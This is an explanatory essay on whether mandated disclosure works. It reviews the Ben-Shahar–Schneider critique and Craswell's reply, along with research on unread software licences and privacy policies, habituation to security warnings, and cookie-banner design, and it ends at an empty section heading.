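# Disclosure fatigue and the evidence on whether mandated disclosure works

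## What mandated disclosure is, and the argument that it fails

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give or publish specified information. It can replace or accompany a rule on the conduct itself. A lender in the United States must state a loan's annual percentage rate (APR), a uniform measure of what the credit costs, before the borrower signs. A surgeon must describe an operation's risks and alternatives before the patient agrees. A pharmacy must give its customers a notice of how it may use their medical records. These duties leave the choice to the weaker party and are meant to help that party choose well, without capping the interest rate or forbidding the operation.

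Mandated disclosure is very common. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred laws that require it. These laws apply to pawnshops, dog breeders, art dealers, car-towing companies, immigration consultants and the police, as well as to banks and hospitals. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call whoever must give the information the "discloser".

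A duty like this can do good in at least three ways. Buyers, patients or borrowers can read the information and choose better among the options already on offer, which Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, calls the static effect. A company that must publish a bad number, and expects people to judge it by that number, may improve it, which is the dynamic effect. Intermediaries such as analysts, journalists, rating bodies, lawyers and regulators can also read the information on other people's behalf, then act on it or pass on a judgment. Much of the disagreement described below depends on which of these routes a critic or defender has in mind, since evidence that buyers ignore a document does not show that firms and specialists ignore it too.

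### Disclosure fatigue

Disclosure fatigue means that people pay less attention to notices as the notices become longer and more numerous. People use the term for three separate problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

Overload occurs when a single document holds more than its reader can take in. The limit can be surprisingly low. American police must recite a suspect's rights before questioning, and researchers who collected these Miranda warnings found that they ranged from 21 to 408 words and averaged about 96. The psychologist Richard Rogers, whose work Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, estimated that a suspect can probably process fewer than 75 words, which would make the average warning too long.

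Accumulation means that even if every notice is short and clear, together they take more time to read than anyone has. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who claim to be the first to point this out, illustrate it with an invented man, Chris Consumer, who spends a day trying to read every legally required disclosure he meets. He reads the warnings on his pills, the sticker on the toaster cord, a towing company's form, 3,350 words of terms on one news site, an 800-word privacy policy on another, a two-page form for a flu shot and the pharmacy's 2,023-word privacy notice. He falls asleep over the papers for refinancing his house and doesn't get to the evening's football until the third quarter. He would have had even more to read if he had also bought a car, chosen a credit card or reviewed his health plan that day.

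Habituation occurs when people respond less to a notice because they have seen it, or something like it, many times before. It can happen even with a one-line notice. The two authors describe something similar when they write of people going numb to mandated disclosures, but they do not separate it from accumulation. The distinction affects which fixes work. Halving the length of a form helps with overload, but it does little about accumulation if dozens of other forms stay the same, and nothing about habituation if the shorter form appears just as often.

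### Why lawmakers like disclosure, and why mandates grow

The *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* published the final version of the article in 2011, and its authors expanded it into a book three years later. Their argument is narrower than the title may suggest. They accept that information often helps people, but deny that giving a stranger a standard set of facts, based on a lawmaker's guess about what that person will need, reliably improves the person's decision. They think the problem is the method itself, not poor execution.

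In their account, legislators and judges mandate disclosure in response to what they call trouble stories, such as a family losing its house or a patient dying. In hindsight, one can nearly always find a fact that would have changed the outcome had it been disclosed. In a well-known California case, a woman died of cervical cancer after her doctor had repeatedly urged her to have a Pap smear without explaining the risks of refusing. A dissenting judge in the lower court had no doubt that she would have paid the $6 for the test had she known them, and the state's supreme court apparently agreed. This reasoning easily leads to a duty on every doctor to tell patients more.

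Disclosure also appeals to lawmakers because it costs the treasury almost nothing and the expense seems to fall on the firms blamed for the problem. It attracts people who believe in free markets as well as people who believe in personal autonomy, and firms tolerate it because the alternative might be worse. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, the model for most American consumer-credit law, passed the Senate by 92 votes to none. Failure does not discredit the idea, because supporters can always conclude that the wording needs more work. Many mortgage disclosures were already in force when the subprime lending disaster arrived, and the housing act that Congress passed in 2008 added another, requiring lenders to disclose a new, all-inclusive APR three days before the deal.

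The same pressures make mandates grow. Somebody can always imagine a reader whose decision one more fact would have changed, and nobody campaigns for a shorter form. Asking the public doesn't help limit disclosures, since 76% of patients in one large study said they would want to hear of any adverse effect of a treatment, however rare. But people struggle with much less information than that. When a Minnesota institute sent out a 16-page report card comparing 38 health plans on 20 measures, consumers found it cumbersome.

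Lawmakers also have no reason to count the total number of disclosures. Ben-Shahar's (2014) summary of the book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, compares public attention to a common pasture that each new mandate depletes a little more. Its example is the mortgage form that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American financial regulator, redesigned after the financial crisis. The new form did well in the bureau's laboratory tests. At a real closing, however, the borrower receives it in a stack of at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages, and no single agency has the power to reduce the stack.

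### The chain of steps

A disclosure can improve a buyer's decision only if the lawmaker, the discloser and the reader all do their parts, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe how each can fail. Their fullest example is the Clery Act, which requires roughly 6,600 American colleges to publish an annual report on campus crime. It grew out of troubling stories, including the rape and murder of a student in her dormitory. The counting rules are hard to follow. Colleges must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, and one expert who audits colleges said she had never found a campus in full compliance. The reports give totals, so a reader must calculate rates to compare a large college with a small one. A college that polices well and encourages students to report crimes will record more crime and look more dangerous. When colleges had to distribute printed copies, a woman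 who used to visit the freshman dormitories on delivery day found trash cans full of them.

That law has problems at nearly every stage, but critics choose examples that support their case, so it may not be typical. The authors also argue more generally that many readers do not want to make the decisions themselves. In one study, patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting information about their care but 33 on wanting to make the decision themselves.

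Craswell, a critic of the argument, has set it out more tidily than its authors did. He divides it into nine steps and admits that the exact number is arbitrary:

1. The lawmaker correctly identifies a problem that needs regulation.
2. The lawmaker correctly decides that disclosure is the best response.
3. The lawmaker picks the right information.
4. The lawmaker designs enforcement that makes firms comply.
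5. The firm works out what it must disclose, and in what format.
6. The reader finds the information.
7. The reader understands it.
8. The reader remembers it until the moment of decision.
9. The reader works out what it implies for the choice, without bias leading the calculation astray.

Neither side puts probabilities on these steps, but the argument gets its force from how many of them must succeed. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, which is generous on the critics' evidence, the chance that all nine succeed is 0.8^9, or about 13%. The chance that the four reader steps all succeed is about 41%.

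| Chance of passing each step | Steps 1 to 5 | Steps 6 to 9 (the reader) | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 81% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 66% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 41% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 24% | 4% |

Every step would have to succeed about 93% of the time for the whole chain to have an even chance of success, so a disclosure can fail even if nobody involved did badly.

The 13% is an average over many laws, and any particular law may be far from it. Steps 1 to 5 happen once for each law, while steps 6 to 9 happen once for each reader. A law that succeeds at the first five steps would therefore help 41% of its readers, and a law that fails at any of those steps would help none.

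The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, and the reader's steps probably are not. Somebody with the schooling and patience to find a clause is more likely to understand it. If the same fifth of readers failed at all four steps, 80% would get through, whereas only 20% would if a different fifth failed each time. Independence gives 41%, and the true figure is higher if the same people tend to fail repeatedly.

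This arithmetic also treats each step as all-or-nothing, so a borrower who misunderstands how lenders compute an APR but still picks the lower one counts as a failure. And it covers only cases where buyers use the form themselves. A newspaper that ranks lenders by APR depends on the lawmaker and the lenders having done their parts, but its readers do not need to have found or understood the original form.

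Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipated that last objection. Some economists and lawyers hold the informed minority hypothesis, the claim that a few buyers who read the terms are enough to discipline sellers for everyone. The two doubt it. If enough careful readers existed, firms would disclose voluntarily to attract them, and the mandate would be unnecessary. The few people who do read such documents are also unlikely to want what everyone else wants. And firms can give readers a benefit that other customers don't get. An arbitration clause in a Comcast contract, for example, let customers opt out if they notified the company, which only those who had read the clause would do. The two also think consumer watchdogs can get information without a mandate and rely largely on their own trials and customer feedback. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections to the informed minority hypothesis are good,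 but their argument about watchdogs is weaker, because they say only that the help from mandates is "not clear" and offer no measurements.

### The harms, and the claim that better design cannot help

The two critics argue that even a useless notice costs money and takes up attention, and that disclosure sometimes does worse. Johns Hopkins Hospital spent $114,528 setting up its programme under the Patient Self-Determination Act, a law on telling patients about advance directives for their care, and thousands of other institutions fall under the same act. Long lists of marginal facts distract readers from the few that matter. There is also some evidence of direct harm. The economist David Dranove and colleagues studied public report cards on health-care providers and concluded that providers became reluctant to treat the most severely ill patients, and that costs rose and outcomes worsened,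 especially for the sick. Daylian Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may feel morally free to exaggerate their advice, and may have a strategic reason to do so if clients are going to discount it.

The most serious harm on the list is that disclosure takes the place of better regulation. This is plausible, given how easily disclosure laws pass, but it is harder to show than the other harms because it requires knowing what a legislature would have done instead.

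Reformers usually answer with simplification. The critics reply that technical words compress complicated ideas, so a writer who avoids them must use more words, which brings overload back. One attempt to simplify the Miranda warning packed several rights into a single 32-word sentence. A single score is short but leaves out what the decision depends on. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015) quotes a passage from the book explaining that an APR lets a borrower compare two thirty-year fixed-rate loans but does not settle whether to accept a penalty for early repayment in return for a lower rate. The critics add that even a good short form would not stay short, because the trouble stories would keep coming. Ben-Shahar concludes that if disclosure could work, it would be working by now.

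This last inference goes too far. Decades of trying may show that no form can make an ordinary borrower a competent judge of mortgages, but not that the forms achieved nothing. The authors concede some moderate successes, mainly among systems that rate products, and describe nutrition labels as relatively successful.

### Craswell's reply: failure by what standard?

Craswell, a Stanford law professor who once worked at the Federal Trade Commission, says he agrees with roughly 85% of what the pair have written, including that lawmakers use disclosure too often and design it badly. But he disputes their conclusion that disclosure is a general failure, because they never say in the article what would count as success.

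Most disclosures, he argues, help some people and not others. Specialists in advertising law use the term "n percent problem" for the difficulty of deciding what percentage of consumers, n, a disclosure must leave worse informed before it counts as a failure. The same difficulty arises at every step. If 20% of consumers remember a notice, has step 8 failed? The nine-step argument does not set a threshold, because it treats each step as either passed or missed.

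He then argues that the critics' own figures can be read differently. They cite findings that 90% of consumers did not understand how an APR relates to a simple interest rate, that only 16% of people on Medicare knew enough to choose between the traditional programme and a managed-care plan, and that 22% could work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of bread from the label. One could equally say that these disclosures may have improved the information of 10%, 16% and 22%. His reading is no better supported than theirs. The figures count who understood something after a disclosure, with no earlier count and no comparison group, so they cannot show the size of the effect, and the 10% may have understood APRs already.

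Craswell asks for studies that count how many people's beliefs became more accurate, became less accurate or did not change, and then weigh the gains against the costs. He found no such study among the many that the article cites. Without such studies, he says, the claim that costs generally far exceed benefits has no empirical basis.

Even the 13% from the table could be enough to justify a notice. Suppose a notice costs $2 per person, counting printing and reading time, and that it helps 13% of the people who receive it and harms nobody. It pays for itself if those it helps save more than about $15 each. A mortgage disclosure could easily save them that much, but a towing company's form might not. In Craswell's example of a drug with a fatal side effect, a disclosure that cut false beliefs about the side effect by only seven or eight percentage points would be a success, even if it left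 many people confused about some minor feature of the product.

The assumption that nobody loses is weak, as he shows with an experiment by Cornelia Pechmann, a marketing researcher. The delivery company UPS had truthfully advertised that it charged three dollars less than Federal Express for delivery by 10:30 the next morning. Of the people who saw the advertisement, 37% wrongly concluded that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5 p.m. the next day. Among people who saw a version with Pechmann's disclaimer that the comparison covered only the 10:30 service, 29% held that false belief. But the share who correctly understood that UPS was cheaper for the 10:30 service was also lower, at 33% compared with 47% without the disclaimer.

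For every hundred viewers, then, the disclaimer prevented eight mistakes about the afternoon price but also prevented fourteen correct beliefs about the morning price. On a simple count, it did more harm than good, unless a mistake about the afternoon price hurt a customer more than 1.75 times as much as lacking a correct belief about the morning price. The experiment tested only one advertisement and one wording, in fairly small print at the bottom, and larger type might have corrected more people. Craswell doubts that this would solve the problem, because the disclosures that do most to correct one belief are often the ones that interfere most with others. The experiment supports both sides a little. It confirms the critics' warning that added information can crowd out useful information, but it also shows that researchers can measure the effect case by case.

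Craswell also objects to the comparison with other kinds of regulation, because the lawmaker's steps are just as hard for someone drafting a ban or a quality standard, who must also find a real problem, choose the right tool, set the right level and write the rule clearly. Firms have to understand a ban too. If each step has a 0.8 chance of success, as in the table, a direct rule would face only the first five steps and succeed 33% of the time, against 13% for disclosure. The reader's steps account for the entire gap. Craswell accepts that information overload counts specifically against disclosure, since the public doesn't have to read a direct rule. Trouble stories and hasty drafting affect both kinds of regulation.

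### Other defenders, and what the critics answered

Ryan Bubb, a law professor at New York University who reviewed the book, finds its account of the buyer persuasive. He restates it using psychology's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and unconscious, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Mandated disclosure usually supplies facts for System 2, but people tend to avoid the effort that System 2 thinking takes. Bubb objects that a disclosure can also target System 1, by trying to push beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction without teaching people anything. He criticises that approach too, but the book's main argument does not apply to it, because it does not depend on careful reading. He says the book replaces one creed with another, which he calls antidisclosurism, and he would rather have regulators test which disclosures work.

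The review also shows that the book partly supplies the standard Craswell had found missing. The book's benchmark is whether people understand their choice well enough to make a well-informed, well-considered decision. The authors acknowledge that some studies find improved understanding, but reply that the improvement does not bring people near that level. Many disclosures surely fail this test, but it is demanding and gives no credit when a borrower understands little about a loan but avoids the worst offer.

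Eric Orts of the Wharton School objects to the book's choice of cases. In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, he asks what is wrong with fuel-economy ratings, greenhouse-gas reporting or the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. He argues that having to report a figure can prompt a firm to examine its own conduct, and adds that audited financial statements probably reduce fraud. These examples are telling because most of them work through the firm's or the intermediary's route, but he offers no measurements. He also cites driver's licences, passports and tax returns, which don't answer the book's argument because they inform the state rather than people who have a choice to make.

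Orts also objects that the book counts private boilerplate as mandated disclosure. For example, it pictures the enormous scroll of iTunes terms, much of which Apple's lawyers wrote to protect Apple. The book partly concedes the point in its story of Chris Consumer, which notes that no statute directly requires a website's terms and that contract law requires only that users be able to read them. Evidence that people ignore such terms still tells us about attention, but it is weaker evidence about documents that a regulator designed to inform.

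The critics do not seem to have answered Craswell by name. The closest reply is Ben-Shahar's argument that cost-benefit analysis of disclosure is futile, because a regulator who tests one form in a laboratory cannot see how it affects people's attention to the other forty-nine. This is a serious objection, and it applies to Pechmann's kind of experiment too. But it also weakens the critics' case, because if nobody can measure the loss of attention across all the forms, nobody can know that it exceeds the benefits.

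*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that nothing need replace mandated disclosure, because it does not work. It also describes intermediaries as better substitutes for mandates, able to do their work without them. That is easy to believe for a product that a magazine can buy and test, but much harder for a company's debts or internal accounts, which an outsider cannot inspect unless somebody makes the company publish them.

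## Whether anyone reads contracts and privacy policies

A disclosure can help people choose only if they open it. Researchers can measure this more easily than understanding, because software can record which web pages a person opened and for how long. The most detailed records concern software licences, the contracts that set out what a buyer may do with a program and what the seller owes if it fails. As with the iTunes terms, the seller's own lawyers write most of this text, so the records are better evidence about people's attention than about mandated disclosure.

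The company PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence offering a possible reward to readers who contacted it. Four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000, as Ayres and Schwartz (2014) recount in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*.

### Browsing records from software shoppers

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence, and most of those who opened it read only a small part. An earlier version of the paper (2009), with the same title, describes the method in detail for a smaller sample of 45,091 households and 66 companies. The more detailed figures below come from that version.

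A research company had recruited a representative panel of American households that agreed to install a program recording every web address they visited and how long they spent there. From the records for January 2007, the authors selected visits to companies that offered software on their own sites and posted a licence there without forcing anyone to agree to it at checkout. They found the web address of each licence and searched the panel's records for it. They counted anyone who kept a licence page open for at least one second as having opened it.

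Many people visit a software company's site just to find a manual or fix a problem, so the authors tried three definitions of a shopper. The table gives the results for companies that charged for their software, with each household's visits to the same company over the month combined.

| Who counts as a shopper | Monthly visits | Licence opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who viewed at least 2 pages | 63,272 | 53 | 0.08% |
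| Anyone who viewed at least 5 pages | 40,697 | 49 | 0.12% |
| Anyone who began to check out | 3,534 | 6 | 0.17% |

The share is tiny under any definition, and it probably overstates reading, since an accidental click can easily last a second. In the broadest group, the median visitor who opened a licence kept it open for 30 seconds. The average licence was 2,277 words long, which would take eight to ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so 30 seconds is enough for about 6% of it.

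To check whether shoppers had learned about the terms elsewhere, Bakos and colleagues looked at visits to 25 popular consumer and technology sites that sometimes discuss licences. Across 148,552 browsing sessions, they found three shoppers who had opened a page with licence information, and one of those pages showed a mock licence. These records would not capture word of mouth, but it seems unlikely that many people learned about the small print of a tax program that way.

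### Why so few readers cannot discipline sellers

Defenders of free contracting have long accepted that most buyers skip the licence. They rely on the informed minority hypothesis, which Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde set out for contract terms in 1979. A seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone the same terms. If bad terms drive away enough readers, the lost sales cost the seller more than it saves on everyone else, so it offers good terms, which also benefit the non-readers. Judges have relied on similar reasoning. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Easterbrook enforced a restriction inside a software package partly on the ground that competition among vendors protects consumers.

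The argument depends on how many shoppers must read the licence before good terms become more profitable for the seller. Suppose a program sells for $50, copies cost nothing to make, and good terms would cost the seller $10 per copy. All 1,000 shoppers would buy on good terms, but those who read the licence would refuse bad ones. With good terms, the seller earns 1,000 × $40, or $40,000. If it offers bad terms and two people read them, it earns 998 × $50, or $49,900. Good terms would earn the seller more only if more than 200 shoppers read the licence.

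More generally, suppose the price is p, good terms add c to the cost of each copy, and a share i of shoppers read the terms. Good terms are at least as profitable as bad ones when p − c ≥ (1 − i)p, which simplifies to i ≥ c/p. The share of shoppers who read must therefore be at least the cost of good terms as a share of the price. Bakos and colleagues put that cost at roughly 20% of the price, based on what software companies charged for a year of maintenance and support, an important term in these licences. Schwartz and Wilde's example required a similar share of readers, between 20% and 30%.

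The 20% is a rough guess, because companies may charge much more for support than it costs them. But even if good terms cost only 2% of the price, sellers would need 20 readers per 1,000 to justify offering them, over ten times as many as the study found. So few readers could protect only terms that cost the seller less than about eight cents on a $50 program, which might include a fairer clause on where to settle disputes but not a decent warranty.

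This is strong evidence against the informed minority in this market, and software was a favourable place to look for one, since online shoppers can compare sellers easily. It does not show that the terms were bad. Marotta-Wurgler's earlier study of 647 licences found that almost all favoured the seller more than the law's default rules did, but many were less one-sided than they could have been. About three quarters of the companies promised free support for a period, most commonly a year. Hardly anybody read the licences containing this expensive promise, so something else must have led sellers to make it, perhaps concern for their reputation.

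### Whether prominent terms get more readers

Perhaps shoppers couldn't find the licences. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model legal rules, took this possibility seriously in 2009 and recommended that online sellers show the licence beside an "I agree" button instead of leaving it behind a link somewhere on the site.

*Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler 2011) used the same January 2007 browsing panel to test whether increased disclosure would lead more shoppers to read licences. The sample had 47,399 households and 81 retailers. At 56 of the retailers, shoppers had to find the licence themselves, and at another 22 they had to click "I agree" next to a link to the text. Among shoppers who began to check out in a single session, 2 of 381 opened the licence when they had to agree to it, compared with 4 of 4,485 when they did not. Averaged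 over six ways of defining a shopping visit, the "I agree" button raised the share who opened the licence by 0.36 percentage points. More than half of that average comes from a single comparison in which three people out of 205 opened the licence.

The remaining three companies put the full text on the screen, so every buyer who reached that page saw it. Buyers who began to check out spent an average of 146 seconds there, though many probably spent most of that time typing in their names and card details. *Divulgación como Mecanismo para prevenir la Falla de Mercado* (2017), a Spanish translation of Marotta-Wurgler's work, reports this figure and also counts how many clicks separated each licence from the normal path to purchase. In visits of at least five pages, shoppers opened 0.28% of licences one click away but only 0.03% of those three clicks away. Shoppers who had to click "I agree"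 opened 0.16%, a lower rate than when the licence was one click away and no agreement was required. Making a licence easier to find does seem to lead more shoppers to open it, but the share who do is still so close to zero that the increase makes no practical difference.

For disclosure to work, reading the terms would also have to change what people buy. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that people who read the licence were equally likely to buy however one-sided the terms were. She scored each licence on 23 common terms, adding a point for each one that favoured the buyer more than the default law did and subtracting one for each that favoured the seller. This finding deserves less weight than the one about reading. Excluding the three companies that showed everyone the text, visitors opened a licence only 44 times in visits of at least five pages, so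 the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on purchases.

### The hours needed to read privacy policies

A privacy policy describes what a company collects about visitors to its website and what it does with the information. American regulators at first left these policies largely to industry, hoping that people would compare them and favour companies that protected privacy. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, asked what it would cost people to read, once a year, the policy of every site they visited.

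To estimate how long one person would take to read the privacy policy of every site they visit, McDonald and Cranor took policies from the 75 most popular websites and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The ABA Journal's summary, *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, reports that the average policy had about 2,500 words and so took ten minutes to read. It also gives their estimate that the average American visited 1,462 sites a year. That comes to 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. Cranor studies these policies professionally, but she told Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, that even she doesn't spend that long on them.

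The estimated reading time depends heavily on the number of sites. An earlier draft, which Dark Reading covered in *Research paper seeks to quantify loss of time spent reading confusing, overwritten privacy policies*, gave a range of 16 to 444 hours a year for 119 to 2,220 sites, or 6 to 215 hours for skimming. McDonald and Cranor estimated the cost of this time in the United States at about $781 billion a year, valuing an hour at home at a quarter of the average wage and an hour at work at twice the wage. The total would change a lot with different assumptions about the value of working time.

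These totals show how much reading time can accumulate even when each document takes only ten minutes. Cutting every policy to half its length would still leave 122 hours of reading a year. The inputs date from 2008, so the totals don't measure today's web, and they don't show what anyone read.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network that the researchers had made up. The participants didn't know it was fake when they signed up. About 74% used a quick sign-up option that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms said that NameDrop could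 share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, and that users would pay for access with their first-born child. About 98% of the participants missed these clauses.

### Fatigue, or a sensible use of time

Disclosure fatigue would explain all these results, but so would the theory that people are usually right not to read. On this view, reading a document is worthwhile if the chance that it will avoid a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the value of the time it takes. For someone who values an hour at $30, ten minutes are worth $5. A 1% chance of avoiding a $100 loss is worth only $1, so ten minutes of reading would not be worthwhile. It would be if the chance were above 5% or the loss above $500.

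The answer depends on the value placed on the reader's time. If this person earns $30 an hour and reads at home, the hour is worth $7.50 under McDonald and Cranor's method, and the ten minutes are worth $1.25. Reading still falls just short of being worthwhile. A six-minute skim would cost 75 cents and would be worth doing if it caught the same problem. The chance of avoiding a loss also depends on whether the buyer has an alternative. If every seller offers the same terms, or the buyer needs the product anyway, reading may achieve nothing, however alarming the terms are.

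Some evidence suggests that people behave as if they weigh the chance of finding a problem in a contract against the time it takes to read. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the licences of smaller companies and of companies offering free software, where they might expect a catch. But these differences were small, and other evidence fits this explanation less well. Marotta-Wurgler found that few shoppers opened the licence even for products costing $500 or more, some of which cost several thousand dollars. At that price, even a small chance of finding a serious problem could justify ten minutes of reading.

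Plaut and Bartlett's *Blind Consent?* (2011) examined why people don't read online click-through agreements. Of 182 American undergraduates surveyed, 147 were non-readers. Common explanations were that the agreements were too long, that they were all the same and that people had no choice but to accept them. In a second study, on a simulated music site, Plaut and Bartlett changed how the agreement addressed these beliefs, and more people read it. A shorter agreement also improved understanding and led more people to refuse the terms. Plaut and Bartlett count this as evidence against the view that people don't read because their capacity for mental effort is limited. The results suggest that not reading is more than a reflex, but students' behavior on a simulated site may not be a good guide to how people behave when they are busy.

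The evidence so far doesn't clearly separate fatigue from rational neglect. PC Pitstop's reward and NameDrop's first-born clause can't separate them, because tired people and calculating people would both have missed text they had no reason to expect. A better experiment would vary the stakes and the number of earlier notices separately. If people read more when they know they could lose more, they are to some extent weighing whether reading is worth the effort. If people who have just clicked through twenty notices read less of the next one than people who have seen none, with the same stakes and text, that points to fatigue. The earlier notices would have to reveal nothing about the last one, since otherwise people might have learned that such notices are dull. Cookie banners would suit such a test because people see so many of them.

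The two explanations call for different remedies. If people are tired, removing the least useful notices should leave them more attention for the rest. If reading a notice takes $5 worth of effort and yields $1 in benefit, removing other notices does not change that. Readers then need an easier way to learn what matters, or better options to choose from once they have learned it. Marotta-Wurgler suggests shorter contracts, standard wording and ratings that summarize the terms, though she doubts that even combining them would get enough people reading to discipline sellers.

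Rational neglect also doesn't prove that the market works well. In the example of the $50 program, 200 readers would protect all 1,000 buyers but would bear the whole cost themselves, about $1,000 of their time at $5 each. Any one of them could stop reading and still get the good terms as long as the others continued. If everybody reasons this way, too few people read. A shorter notice makes reading easier, but each person would still rather leave it to somebody else. In that case, a rule on the terms themselves may do more good, an option Marotta-Wurgler keeps open as a last resort.

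## How repeated notices lose their effect

To find out whether people tire of notices, researchers have to show the same person many of them and see whether the response weakens. Computer security is well suited to this because browsers and phones often interrupt people with warnings, and software records whether they stop or carry on. Medical software keeps similar records of the alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Most of these warnings are only a few lines long, so the time needed to read them matters much less than it does for privacy policies.

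### Habituation and dilution

*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, describes habituation as a kind of learning. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the brain responds less, and the person relies on memory instead of looking closely. Each repetition strengthens the model. After a day without the warning, the model fades a little and some attention returns. A warning that looks different doesn't match the model, so the person looks again.

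Dilution happens when people learn to ignore warnings about dangerous things because they see so many about harmless ones. Suppose heeding a warning costs someone $5 worth of trouble and saves $40 when the danger is real. If 5 warnings out of 10 are real, heeding one saves $20 on average, and heeding all ten leaves the person $150 better off. If 40 more warnings look the same but concern harmless things, only 5 in 50 are real, and heeding one saves $4 on average but still costs $5. A sensible person then ignores all fifty, including the five real ones, and loses the $150 benefit.

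This person may be paying full attention, so dilution is closer to the rational neglect of the previous section than to fatigue. The two problems also need different remedies, because a rest or a new layout should help with habituation but would not make an unreliable warning more reliable.

### Following the same people for days and weeks

Vance and colleagues first looked for habituation in the brain. They scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days while tracking their eye movements. Each day, the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each. Twenty kept the same form, and the other 20 varied, with changes such as a red background or a zooming animation. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some new each day, to distinguish habituation from general tiredness. As the warnings repeated, activity in the brain's visual areas fell and people's eyes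 settled on fewer points. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week, though more slowly for the warnings that varied. Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes an earlier imaging study that found a dramatic drop in visual processing after the second showing.

The first experiment had only fifteen participants, and they saw hundreds of images in half an hour, which few computer users do. The scans also didn't measure whether anyone would have obeyed the warnings. So the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 102 students downloaded and ranked three phone apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions that the app requested, and students saw about five warnings a day. The researchers told them not to download apps that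 requested any of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging the user's credit card, and the students had to pass a quiz on these instructions.

At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. The decline was gradual. In the study's statistical model, each warning a student had already seen lowered the odds of refusing by about 2.7% if the warnings were fixed and 1.2% if they changed. Students saw an average of 71 warnings each. Over that many warnings, these reductions would take the refusal rate from 87% to about 50% with fixed warnings and 74% with changing ones, close to the observed rates.

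This experiment comes closer to isolating habituation than the other evidence covered so far, because both groups had the same stakes and instructions. Both started at 87%, so the changing warnings don't seem to have been more alarming at first. But dilution probably also had an effect. Almost two thirds of the warnings listed only harmless permissions, and nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, because the researchers had checked that all the apps were safe. Both groups experienced this, so dilution can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them at the end. Dilution and impatience with a repetitive task could each explain some of the 11-point fall among students whose warnings changed.

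Habituation can also make people miss new information. Vance and colleagues describe experiments by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people repeatedly dismissed the same message before its text changed. In one, only 14% noticed the change immediately. In another, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

### Cookie banners and dialogs that look like licences

People may carry a habit from one kind of notice to a similar one. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to agree, the opposite of what social psychology had led the researchers to expect. People were more likely to agree when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell argue that clicking through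 so many licences had trained people to accept anything that looked like one.

That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not vary how many licences people had seen before. Some users may have thought that a dialog resembling a licence was compulsory and that the polite version gave them a real choice.

Cookie banners are the most familiar case of notice fatigue. European law requires websites to get visitors' consent before storing most tracking files, known as cookies, on their devices. After the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018, about 62% of popular European websites showed a banner. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested different banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website over four months.

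Small changes in the design of cookie banners greatly changed how visitors responded. In the bottom left corner, a banner got a response from 37.1% of visitors, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. When the banner listed categories of cookies or individual companies, about 30% of phone users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything if every box was already ticked, but fewer than 0.1% did if the boxes started empty. Utz and colleagues then checked the effect of ticked boxes against about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites. Among visitors who either accepted or declined, 98.8% accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 5.6% when they were empty.

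Repetition can't explain these differences, because the researchers assigned the banners in rotation and each group should have seen about as many banners elsewhere. Habit may still help explain why design matters so much, since a person who just wants the banner gone will choose whatever is easiest. Of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked on a banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them and 13 mentioned habit. But only 110 people answered the survey, and they may have been unusually irritated by banners.

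Clicks on consent notices are a poor guide to what people want. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) found that people agreed to more purposes for data collection when they saw a highlighted button that selected all of them. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen, and more of them regretted it.

### Browser warnings that people heed

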